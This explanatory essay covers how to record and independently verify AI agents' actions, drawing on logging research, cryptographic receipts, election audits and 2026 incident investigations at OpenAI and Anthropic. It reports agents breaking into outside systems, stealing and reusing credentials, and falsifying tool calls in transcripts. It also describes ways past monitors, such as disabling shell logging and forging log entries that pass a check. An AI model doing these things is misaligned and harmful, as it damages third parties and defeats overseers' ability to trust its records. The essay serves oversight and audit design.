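A proxy doesn't record actions that bypass it. Many agents can run code, and a script written by the model could connect directly to the database if it found a password, so the engineer has to block other routes. Dai and colleagues did this when they built the separate ledger for their tests of coding agents. They ran each agent in a private network whose only exit was a proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs with this arrangement. The proxy logged every message to and from the model, and another recorder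 logged each program that started and each file that changed.

The ledger needed both recorders. In one experiment, the researchers had the runtime change failing test results to passes before sending them to the model. The proxy recorded the false results because those were what the runtime had sent. The other recorder had logged the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

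They also gave a model the comparison rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false statements to 100 logs without being detected. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log, and the original check accepted every one because it tested only whether the sentence was in the ledger. The researchers fixed this by letting each ledger entry support only one log entry, but the stricter check raised false alarms on 2 of 21 accurate logs from one agent.

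The service an agent acts on has the most direct evidence of an effect. The shop's live database can keep its own history of changes, which would contain the wrong house number if the agent sent one. It would have no entry if the update never arrived or if the runtime updated the test database by mistake.

However, if an agent and a person share an account, the service's log may not show which of them acted. For email, Zhao and colleagues recommend recording which program sent each message. The service's operator also controls the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) cites AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud, which uses digests to detect changes but still requires customers to trust Amazon. Such trust is usually reasonable, but not in a dispute with Amazon.

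### Tracing an agent in the operating system

The operating system is a good place to record the actions of an agent that works on files and runs commands, because almost everything the agent does passes through it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder built with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Engineers can use the recorder without changing the agent's code.

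AgentSight copies the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption. It also records kernel events, such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to another computer. It then looks for events that belong to the agent or its subprocesses, follow a model's reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, or share a filename, web address or command with that reply. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions made an agent send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the sequence from opening the page to uploading the file.

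This method can lose track of actions that happen later. For example, an agent might write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The scheduler starts the script long after the agent has exited, so the script is neither a subprocess of the agent nor close in time to any reply. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose labeling each file the agent writes. A program that opens the file inherits the label, so if the script later makes a network connection, an investigator can trace it to the exchange with the model that led to it.

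AgentLoupe traced a delayed attack of this kind in a case study. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would have missed the attack because of its design, but they leave a side-by-side test to future work. They have not measured how often their labels spread to unrelated programs or fail to reach related ones.

Both teams timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three kinds of task with and without a recorder. They used different computers and different versions of the agent. The table shows how much time the recorder added.

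| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a project's code | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

AgentSight's average is the same in both sets of tests, but the figures for individual tasks are rough. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times and Bao and colleagues five times, and an agent's speed varies from run to run. With its labels switched off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compiling 0.1% faster, which can only be noise. Still, a slowdown of a few per cent is small enough for most users to leave such a recorder on.

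A kernel log can be very large, so *AgentSpy* (2026) leaves out most calls that act on a file already open, since the log already includes the file's name. It turns the rest into a graph of the programs the agent ran, the files it read or changed, and the computers it contacted. It doesn't use a model to interpret the log, and the same log always produces the same graph. The graph can show that an agent changed a file, but not what it wrote there.

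Recording kernel events is less useful for the shop's agent. When it changes an address, the kernel events on its computer are mostly a connection to the database server and some data sent over it. These events look much the same whether the new address is 14 Harbour Road or 40 Harbour Road, unless the recorder also reads the data before encryption. An agent with administrator rights could also switch the recorder off. Sending each entry to another computer straight away would protect the earlier entries, but the agent's later actions would go unrecorded.

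### Checking a self-report against three recorders

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) combines outside recorders with an agent's own account. Vispute and Kadam work at Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, and their agent investigates database faults. At each step, the agent writes down what it intended to do, which tools it called, what it observed and what it concluded. Engineers can use these accounts to study hundreds of investigations at once, for example to see how often the agent changes its plan after the first step.

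Since the agent might misreport its own calls, Vispute and Kadam propose three recorders, which they call interceptors:

1. **Tool servers.** Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool calls. Engineers wrap each MCP server in a small program that passes messages through and copies every request and response to a file.
2. **Shell commands.** Bash, a program that runs typed commands, logs each command just before running it, with its arguments and the time.
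3. **Files.** A background program watches the agent's working folders and logs each file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

The agent can read these logs but has no permission to change them. They also stay on the host computer when the session ends.

The shell log has a large gap because Bash logs the command that starts a Python script but not what the script does. Bash logs each command before running it, so the log also includes commands that fail. Vispute and Kadam write that the agent cannot disable this logging, but in ordinary Bash, the command `trap - DEBUG` turns it off for the rest of that shell session. The log would at least contain that command. The file watcher catches some of what a script does, but only in the folders it watches. It logs the file's path but not its contents, so it would not catch a wrong value written to the right file.

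After each session, a program called the reconciler compares the agent's account with the three logs. It looks for recorded calls missing from the account and for reported calls missing from the logs. Where a call appears in both, it checks the tool's name and then the inputs. The result is a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which the reconciler, not the agent, adds to the session's file. The score has five parts:

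- MCP coverage
- shell coverage
- the tool match rate
- the fabrication rate
- the hidden call rate

Vispute and Kadam give no formulas for the parts or for combining them. Some parts probably overlap. If coverage means the share of recorded calls that the agent reported, every hidden call also lowers coverage, so the score may count one omission twice. Judging by their names, none of the five parts measures the accuracy of the inputs or the agent's file changes, although the reconciler checks inputs and has a log of file changes.

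### Montreal and Ashburn

The input check catches a mistake that Vispute and Kadam describe from their own deployment. An agent reported that it had searched the Montreal region, but the tool call it sent contained "region=Ashburn". The agent reported the one call it made and named the right tool, so the coverage and name checks would both pass. The MCP recorder would have a copy of the request, and comparing the inputs in that copy with the agent's account would expose the distortion.

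The fidelity score might not reflect this error, though. If the tool match rate covers only tool names, all five parts of the score could be perfect in a session with the error. An engineer who looked at the score but not the list of mismatches would miss it.

The check also depends on where the agent wrote "Montreal". The agent's account has one field for a sentence stating the purpose of a step and another for the inputs to each tool. If the agent wrote "Montreal" in the sentence but copied "Ashburn" correctly into the inputs, the two sets of inputs would match. Vispute and Kadam expect the reconciler's output to reveal such contradictions, but they give no rule for comparing a sentence with a tool's inputs.

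A mismatch also wouldn't show which region the agent should have searched. An engineer would have to read the original request to find out. If the fault was in Ashburn, the agent searched the right region and misreported it, but if the fault was in Montreal, the agent searched the wrong region and may have based its diagnosis on that region's data.

Vispute and Kadam have not evaluated the score, but they plan to report its average, the kinds of mismatch it finds, and whether it falls as investigations get longer. They also do not say how often their agent confused regions. Dai and colleagues' tests with planted errors are better evidence that the general method works.

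### A false entry that passes every test

Some proposals try to make the log itself trustworthy by signing and chaining its entries. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In a hash chain, each entry also contains a digest of the previous entry. A digest is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes it.

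Suppose the shop's runtime signs and chains its log, and the crash from the address example happens again. After the restart, the log has three entries. The digests here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Digest of the previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up customer 59751: success | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Changed address to 40 Harbour Road: success | 7c1e | b94a |
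| 3 | Sent confirmation to customer: success | b94a | 2d07 |

Entry 2 is false, since the database still has 12 Mill Lane, but the log passes verification. An auditor's program computes the digest of entry 1, gets 7c1e, and finds the same digest in entry 2. It then computes the digest of entry 2, gets b94a, and finds that in entry 3. All three signatures match the runtime's public key.

If an engineer later corrects entry 2 to "failed", its digest changes to, say, 51f8. Entry 3 still contains the old digest, b94a, so the log fails verification even though it is now accurate. The engineer should leave entry 2 unchanged and add the correction as a fourth entry.

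Anyone with the runtime's secret key could change entry 2 without detection by signing the new version, putting 51f8 in entry 3 and signing entry 3 again. Even without the key, someone could delete entry 3, since the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. The usual remedy, described in *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a system for screening AI-designed genomes, is for someone else to keep the latest digest and the number of entries. An auditor who already held the digest 2d07 and the count of three would notice either change.

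That auditor still could not tell that entry 2 was false, because 2d07 is the digest of a log that already contained the false entry. If the runtime had also opened another customer's file without logging it, the chain would have no gap. The signatures and digests show that the log has not changed since the runtime wrote it, but the log could still be false or incomplete.

Dai and colleagues tested this with Aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then made it write false records, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but their outside ledger exposed the error each time.

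### Having the service sign

A signature is more trustworthy if the signer has no reason to hide the agent's mistakes. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service the agent acts on should sign the receipt. In the proposed protocol, Sello, the service records the type of action, the outcome, the time, and digests of the input and output. It encrypts this record so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The runtime cannot forge a receipt without the service's key. Basu's receipts come from the runtime, so, as Figuera notes, they offer no protection if whoever runs the agent is dishonest.

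In the three-entry example, the database would have issued no receipt for the change of address. The missing receipt would contradict entry 2 as long as the owner knew that the database always issues one, which is a strong assumption. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no incentive to issue receipts and could collude with the agent's operator. The shop also runs its own database, so a receipt from it would help the shop find faults in its runtime but would be weak evidence for a customer in a dispute with the shop.

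### *Verifiability-First Agents*

In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) puts a wrapper between the agent and its tools. For every call, the wrapper creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, and digests of the arguments and the result, and a separate local service signs it. Other programs, some of them small language models, read the receipts and compare the agent's actions with a written list of what it may do. If something looks wrong, they can ask the agent for an explanation, or the system can pause the agent.

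Gupta claims that an agent cannot act undetected in this system, because every valid tool call passes through the wrapper. But an action that bypasses the wrapper has no receipt, so a signature cannot help detect it. The agents in the tests could run code, so the claim holds only if their scripts could reach files and the network only through the wrapper. Gupta does not describe any test of that condition.

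The results also give reason for doubt. The receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in only 85% of 150 test runs, though this was better than the 73% for a simpler log monitor. Some figures in the text also disagree with the results table. The text reports that the system detected problems 12.4% faster than the log monitor, but the table gives detection times of 11.9 and 21.8 seconds respectively, a difference of 45%. The false alarm rate is under 7% in the text and 9% in the table.

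### *Proof of Execution*

Rhodes and Kang's *Proof of Execution* (2026) deals with completeness more directly. Their system uses separate components to propose, approve, carry out and record each action. Only the Effector, which carries out actions, has the passwords needed to change anything. Before each change, it must send an entry to the Recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement.

Every change therefore has an entry, provided nothing else can make changes and the Recorder's key is safe. This is a good argument that the log is complete, but the signature only prevents someone from forging the acknowledgement. If an administrator's password leaks to the agent, the agent can change the database without making an entry, and every signature in the log will still be valid.

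Rhodes and Kang include this risk in their main result. In simplified form, it is:

chance of accepting a bad run ≤ chance of breaking the cryptography + *ε*<sub>tc</sub> + *ε*<sub>dep</sub> + *ε*<sub>clock</sub>

Here *ε*<sub>tc</sub> is the chance that a change escapes the log, *ε*<sub>dep</sub> is the chance that an action depended on an input nobody declared, and *ε*<sub>clock</sub> is the chance of a fault in the Recorder's clock. The result also assumes that nobody has compromised the Recorder. With good cryptography, the first term is negligible, so the system's reliability depends on the other three. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate these three, which they say depend on how carefully an organisation runs its systems.

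Their argument also establishes only that the design prevents omissions. The Recorder makes its entry before the Effector makes the change, so a crash between the two leaves an entry for a change that never happened, which is the fault in the three-entry example. An engineer would need to add a read-back after each change to catch this kind of fabrication.

The prototype adds about 2.7 milliseconds per run. This was 65.9% of the 4.1 milliseconds a single action took, and 4.4% of the time for a batch of fifty parallel actions. Most real agents spend seconds waiting for a model, so the delay would add very little to their total run time.

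The prototype also rejected every attack in tests of 10,000 trials each. In some trials, the Effector made changes without approval, and in others, someone altered, reordered or deleted log entries. Rhodes and Kang point out that the rejections follow from the design and do not establish that the system is secure. The program could detect the missing approvals because the unapproved changes were in the log. An agent acting with a leaked password would leave no log entry for the program to check.

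### The Internet-Drafts

Several people have proposed standard formats for these records through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and each version expires after six months. The drafts by Sharif, Msebenzi and Sahu are individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted as standards.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log with a hash chain and optional signatures. This version of the draft expired on 29 September 2026. Sharif wrote it partly to meet Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging. The draft gives August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but Zhao and colleagues report that they now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Zhao and colleagues also note that Article 12 does not specify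 which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

In Sharif's format, the agent's own key signs the entries, so a valid signature does not make them independent of the agent. The log also stores a digest of each tool's arguments instead of the arguments themselves, which protects customers' privacy but limits what an investigator can learn. Someone with a reference record could compute the digest of "40 Harbour Road" and compare it with the log, provided both records formatted the arguments identically. If the digests differed, the log alone would not show whether the agent had sent 14 Harbour Road or some other address. Nian and colleagues would count such an action as covered but not recoverable.

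Deletion is a bigger weakness. Privacy law may require an organisation to remove a customer's data from its log, so Sharif lets it replace an entry with a marker called a tombstone. The tombstone contains the deleted entry's digest, so the rest of the chain still verifies. But the next entry also contains that digest, and anyone who can edit the log could copy it into a tombstone of their own. An auditor could not use the old signature to detect this, because the entry it covered no longer exists. The auditor would see that an entry was missing but could not tell from the chain whether the organisation had deleted it to obey the law or to hide a mistake.

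*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) is much clearer about the limits of such a format. The signer is a separate component that runs alongside the agent and enforces its rules. Sahu warns that someone with the signer's key can sign events that never happened, that unrecorded actions leave no trace, and that anyone can cut entries from the end. Sahu also rejects the claim that "this log shows everything the agent did". An auditor can verify the log without a network connection or outside service, which suits isolated computers, but must get the latest digest from elsewhere to detect a shortened log.

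Msebenzi (2026), in *The evidence.\* Family*, requires entries for actions that failed, timed out or were refused, as well as for those that succeeded. The software must also report any failure to record an action, since an unlogged action later looks the same as one that never happened. These rules are useful for an honest operator, but Msebenzi acknowledges that a dishonest one can sign a false entry, or keep two different histories of the same session and show each to a different auditor. Publishing the latest digest in a public log would make conflicting histories easier to catch. Msebenzi still forbids operators from describing the result as third-party attested, because the public log contains no evidence about the action itself.

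Sahu lists seven other drafts for similar records, including those by Sharif and Msebenzi. A common format would make logs from different agents easier to compare but would not provide the second record needed to find an omission. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future guidance name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and require its records to be compared regularly with the agent's log. For the shop, the second record could be the database's change history for addresses, the mail server's log for messages and the bank's records for refunds.

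## When the agent and the recorder come from one vendor

IBM made both the punches in the 514 and the brushes that checked them, and the check was still useful. Offices trusted it with their payrolls, so a reader could fairly ask why an agent's vendor shouldn't also supply the recorder.

IBM's check worked well partly because the 514's faults were mostly mechanical, such as a broken punch or a dirty brush. Such faults usually affect one part at a time, so a broken punch in column 30 was no reason to expect a faulty brush there too. It hardly mattered that the same company had made both parts.

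The office also kept the cards. A clerk who doubted the comparing magnets could compare a copy with its source by eye or run the deck through another machine. If IBM had sold a check that passed bad cards, its customers could have found out from the cards without asking IBM. IBM also charged extra for comparing, so it had a commercial reason to sell a check that found mistakes.

These conditions only partly hold for an agent's log. Some faults, such as a lost connection or a full disk, are like a dirty brush, and a vendor's recorder can catch many of them if it runs as a separate program. But a bug is present in every copy of the software and has the same effect whenever the same conditions arise. If the runtime loses any address containing an accented letter, and the recorder reads tool calls with the same code, both lose the address every time.

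A customer can check what an agent did in the customer's own systems. A shop, for example, can look up an address in its database. If the agent ran a script on the vendor's servers, the shop can't check the result because it receives only the vendor's record. The vendor may also have to pay for any damage the agent did, and its log may be the main evidence.

### Code, administrators and interests

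A common-cause failure occurs when one fault or interest defeats both a system and the check on it. A vendor's agent and recorder can share code, administrators and interests, and removing one of these links leaves the others.

The vendor can reduce the code that the agent and recorder share by having a separate team write the recorder. But if one administrator's password opens both systems, a thief, a careless engineer or the agent could still change both the log and the record meant to check it. The vendor could prevent this by sending each entry to storage that only the customer controls. Msebenzi proposes a similar separation for signatures, requiring the business running the agent to publish its own public key rather than rely on one published by the software's vendor.

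When one vendor supplies both the agent and the recorder, its interests can undermine the check even without a bug or break-in. The vendor's managers decide which events to record, how long to keep them and what to show an investigator. They might stop recording file reads to save storage, and a customer might later need those entries.

| Second recorder | Shares code with the runtime? | Shares administrators? | Shares the vendor's interest? |
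|---|---|---|---|
| Another part of the vendor's runtime | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Open-source recorder on the vendor's servers | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Vendor's recorder, writing to the customer's storage | Mostly | Not once it has written the entry | Yes |
| Another company's recorder, run by the customer | Little | No | No |
| The bank's or mail server's own records | Little | No | Usually not |

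The customer has an interest in what the log shows too. A shop that sent a parcel to the wrong house might prefer a log that blames the agent. The bank usually has less reason to care who was at fault, which is another advantage of the counterparties' records.

### Actions that both recorders miss

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions. Recorder A catches 180 of them, recorder B catches 190, and 178 appear in both records. An investigator who has only the two records doesn't know the total but can try to estimate it.

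The usual method comes from counting wildlife. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Here, A caught 178 of the 190 actions in B's record, or 93.7%. If A catches the same share of all actions, the total is:

180 ÷ (178 ÷ 190) = 180 × 190 ÷ 178 ≈ 192

Together, the two records contain 180 + 190 − 178 = 192 different actions. The estimate therefore implies that almost no actions are missing from both records, but 8 are.

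The method fails because it assumes that A catches the same share of the actions B missed as of the ones B caught. A caught only two of the ten actions B missed. If the recorders had failed independently, on average they would both have caught 180 × 190 ÷ 200 = 171 actions and both missed only one. The formula would then have given the correct total, 180 × 190 ÷ 171 = 200.

The estimate becomes more misleading as the recorders become more alike. Two identical copies of A would record the same 180 actions, so the formula would give a total of 180, even though both copies missed another 20.

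A customer can look for shared blind spots by having the agent carry out known actions. If there is a 4% chance that both recorders will miss any given action, as in the example, a test of 50 actions has a 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%, chance of finding at least one gap. But if the missed actions are all of one kind, such as scheduled scripts, a test that doesn't include that kind will find nothing.

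### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Having a different team write the recorder may not make its mistakes independent of the agent's. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked their answers against a separate reference program.

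Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, only about 126 shared failures would have been expected if the failures had been independent.

Some of the programmers had made the same natural mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Two teams writing recorders could similarly both assume that each tool call runs only once, and so fail to record retries.

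Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of running several versions of a program side by side, and his colleagues objected that the students' development methods weren't rigorous enough for a fair test. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had claimed only that engineers couldn't assume the versions would fail independently, not that the technique was useless. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a theoretical reason for this in 1985. If some inputs are harder than others for everyone, programmers who never speak to each other will still tend to write programs that fail on the same ones. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller added in 1989 that deliberately using different methods could help, because an input hard for one method may be easy for another.

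Knight and Leveson's counts also show that imperfect independence can be worth having. A single program failed, on average, on about 700 inputs in a million. Taking the majority answer of three programs would have reduced this to about 37, averaged over every possible trio. If the programs had failed independently, it would have fallen to about one. Les Hatton used the same data in 1997 to argue that several versions could be better than one very good version.

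A second recorder from the same vendor can be worth its cost, but the customer can't reliably estimate the chance that both will fail by multiplying their failure rates. Putting the second recorder somewhere else, such as at the database, probably helps more than having another team write it for the same place.

### Checking an election without trusting the machine

Election officials have a similar problem when one company supplies the machines that record and count the votes. Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed a remedy in *On the Notion of "Software Independence" in Voting Systems* (2006). A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the election's outcome. The software may still contain bugs or deliberate fraud, but someone must be able to detect any effect on the outcome without relying on the software. The United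 States added this requirement to its federal guidelines for voting systems in 2021.

Paper ballots are the usual way to check an election result without the vendor's code or cooperation. Voters mark a ballot by hand or check one a machine has printed, and a scanner counts it. Officials then draw a random sample of the ballots, read them by eye and compare them with the scanner's result. If the sample doesn't support the result well enough, they count more ballots, and if necessary all of them.

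The paper ballot has the same role as the finished card in the 514, and some American voters voted on punched cards. In Florida in 2000, officials argued over cards where the voter had only partly pushed out the piece of paper, but they still had the cards to examine.

People still have to do the checking. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Matthew Bernhard and colleagues held a mock election with machines that changed one vote on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over their ballots, and only 6.6% told a poll worker about an error.

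For an agent, the equivalent rule would be that an undetected fault in the vendor's software must not be able to cause an undetectable error in the log. The shop can meet this rule for changes of address if its database keeps its own history and someone compares that history with the log. When an agent works entirely on the vendor's computers, the customer has nothing like the paper ballot, and would have to move the agent's work to its own computers or at least send the agent's requests through a proxy it controls.

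### OpenAI's records and METR's investigation

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI reports that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it linked the intrusion to its agents the next day. OpenAI had found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI's server name also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI therefore worked out what its own agents had done partly from the victim's records.

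OpenAI then let outsiders examine its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research. The three received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI produced and supplied all this material. The investigators could ask for more but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction.

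METR tested the transcripts for completeness much as financial auditors do. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. This was a good test because different software had stored the messages and the transcripts. But the test couldn't detect activity missing from both, and the agents had also communicated elsewhere.

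Agents may also have had unwanted administrator access to both sets of records. By 19 July, they had administrator access to the system that stored the messages, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way but couldn't rule this out.

In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command when another had run. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but it acknowledges that a sufficiently successful falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. A log is therefore not safe from the model just because the runtime wrote it, although Basu's receipts rely on the assumption that it is.

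Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The analysis agents missed a lot of data for one draft chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. METR found no case of deliberate deception by its analysis agents but wasn't confident it would have noticed one. A model from another company would have reduced this risk, though it might have made some of the same mistakes.

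Other matters were harder to check or outside the agreed scope:

- **Times.** The transcripts had no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed them and tested its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.
- **Earlier events.** METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server that agents had been using to communicate. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, and it attested that METR was missing no critical steps from that period.
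- **Later events.** The investigation stopped at 13 July, so it didn't cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.
- **The main model.** METR couldn't question the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts, access to the models and interviews with staff. At OpenAI, METR got most of the relevant transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but it could use only the less important of the two models.

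OpenAI improved the evidence after METR pointed out the gaps. It had first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. It then invited the team back and supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

METR took no payment, though it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR could state whether important redactions remained. METR admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions. Still, an investigator who needs the vendor's permission to return is less independent than an election official who has the ballots and can recount them.

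### Anthropic's review of its own transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 of its own transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR that had not yet begun, it discovered a set that the search had missed. One of those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

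In its September assessment, Anthropic describes a much wider search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding four known incidents again is a weak test of such a search. A search that misses one incident in five would still have about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of finding all four. The search could find only what was in the transcripts. This limit is probably less of a worry than at OpenAI, since Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, but that finding also comes from the transcripts.

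Anthropic also corrected its earlier explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as their reasoning repeatedly stated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. One type of automated monitor would have made a similar mistake and missed the most serious incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Since this monitor was a model reading another model's self-report, the same false account could mislead both.

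Anthropic published the full transcript of that incident, so anyone can test its reading of the case. But readers have to trust Anthropic's search to accept the claim about the other 481 million. Anthropic also relied on models to classify many results and couldn't check all of their decisions by hand. It signed an agreement giving METR access, for an initial eight weeks, to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

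In a separate incident, an outside tester held the records. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, discovered during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5 that the model had taken unsanctioned actions against real people. AISI (2026) investigated the case, and Anthropic analyzed it separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the problem occurred in nine of 43 runs. AISI wasn't a neutral party, because it had deliberately left internet access on during the tests. But AISI and Anthropic were responsible for different mistakes, and neither relied on the other's account of the runs.

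### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates logs mainly for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Article 12 requires that these systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Logs from some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must also include the start and end of each use and the names of the people who verified the result.

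Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 gives the same duty to the deployer, the business using the system. Both must normally keep them for at least six months, and authorities can ask the provider for access. Neither article requires a second recorder or a test for missing actions. If all the logs are on the vendor's servers, the vendor may be the only party with logs to keep.

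Six months is also rather short. Anthropic didn't identify its January incident until August, so a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have lost the evidence.

These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them. They start in December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The shop's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a laboratory test that reached real systems by accident.

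### The vendor's case

Vendors have good reasons to make the main recorder themselves. They know where their software handles each action, and they can record refused calls and the model's reasoning, which a customer's database never receives. They can also update the recorder whenever the agent changes. An outside company would have to keep up with those changes and might miss actions because it didn't know about a new tool.

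Outside investigation is expensive too. METR's $400,000 in credits paid for only six days of analysis, and OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of text). Few customers could arrange an investigation like that after every complaint. Regularly comparing the agent's log with an existing database history costs much less.

Privacy is a serious objection to copying everything to a second party. An agent's transcript may contain a customer's address, medical details or private messages, and each new copy is another that someone could steal. Security is also a problem, because records can contain passwords and methods of attack. OpenAI reports that agents in one of its later test runs recovered secret keys that earlier agents had left in readable files, and used them to regain administrator access. A carelessly kept archive of agent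 records could expose keys in the same way.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes this case for keeping some information private, adding that some of it is also commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give METR staff access similar to an employee's and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. This arrangement is much better than asking outsiders to review a finished report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had to work that way in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relying solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions.

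Even when an outside assessor has good access, the public may see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, so readers could see how much they had to take on trust, but they couldn't check the evidence themselves.

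These arguments justify limits on who can read a vendor's records, but they don't mean the vendor has to hold the only copy. To protect against later changes to the records, a vendor could give each customer the latest digest of its hash chain, which reveals none of the entries. The shop can check changes of address by comparing the log with its own database history every night, and it needs nothing else from the vendor to do this.
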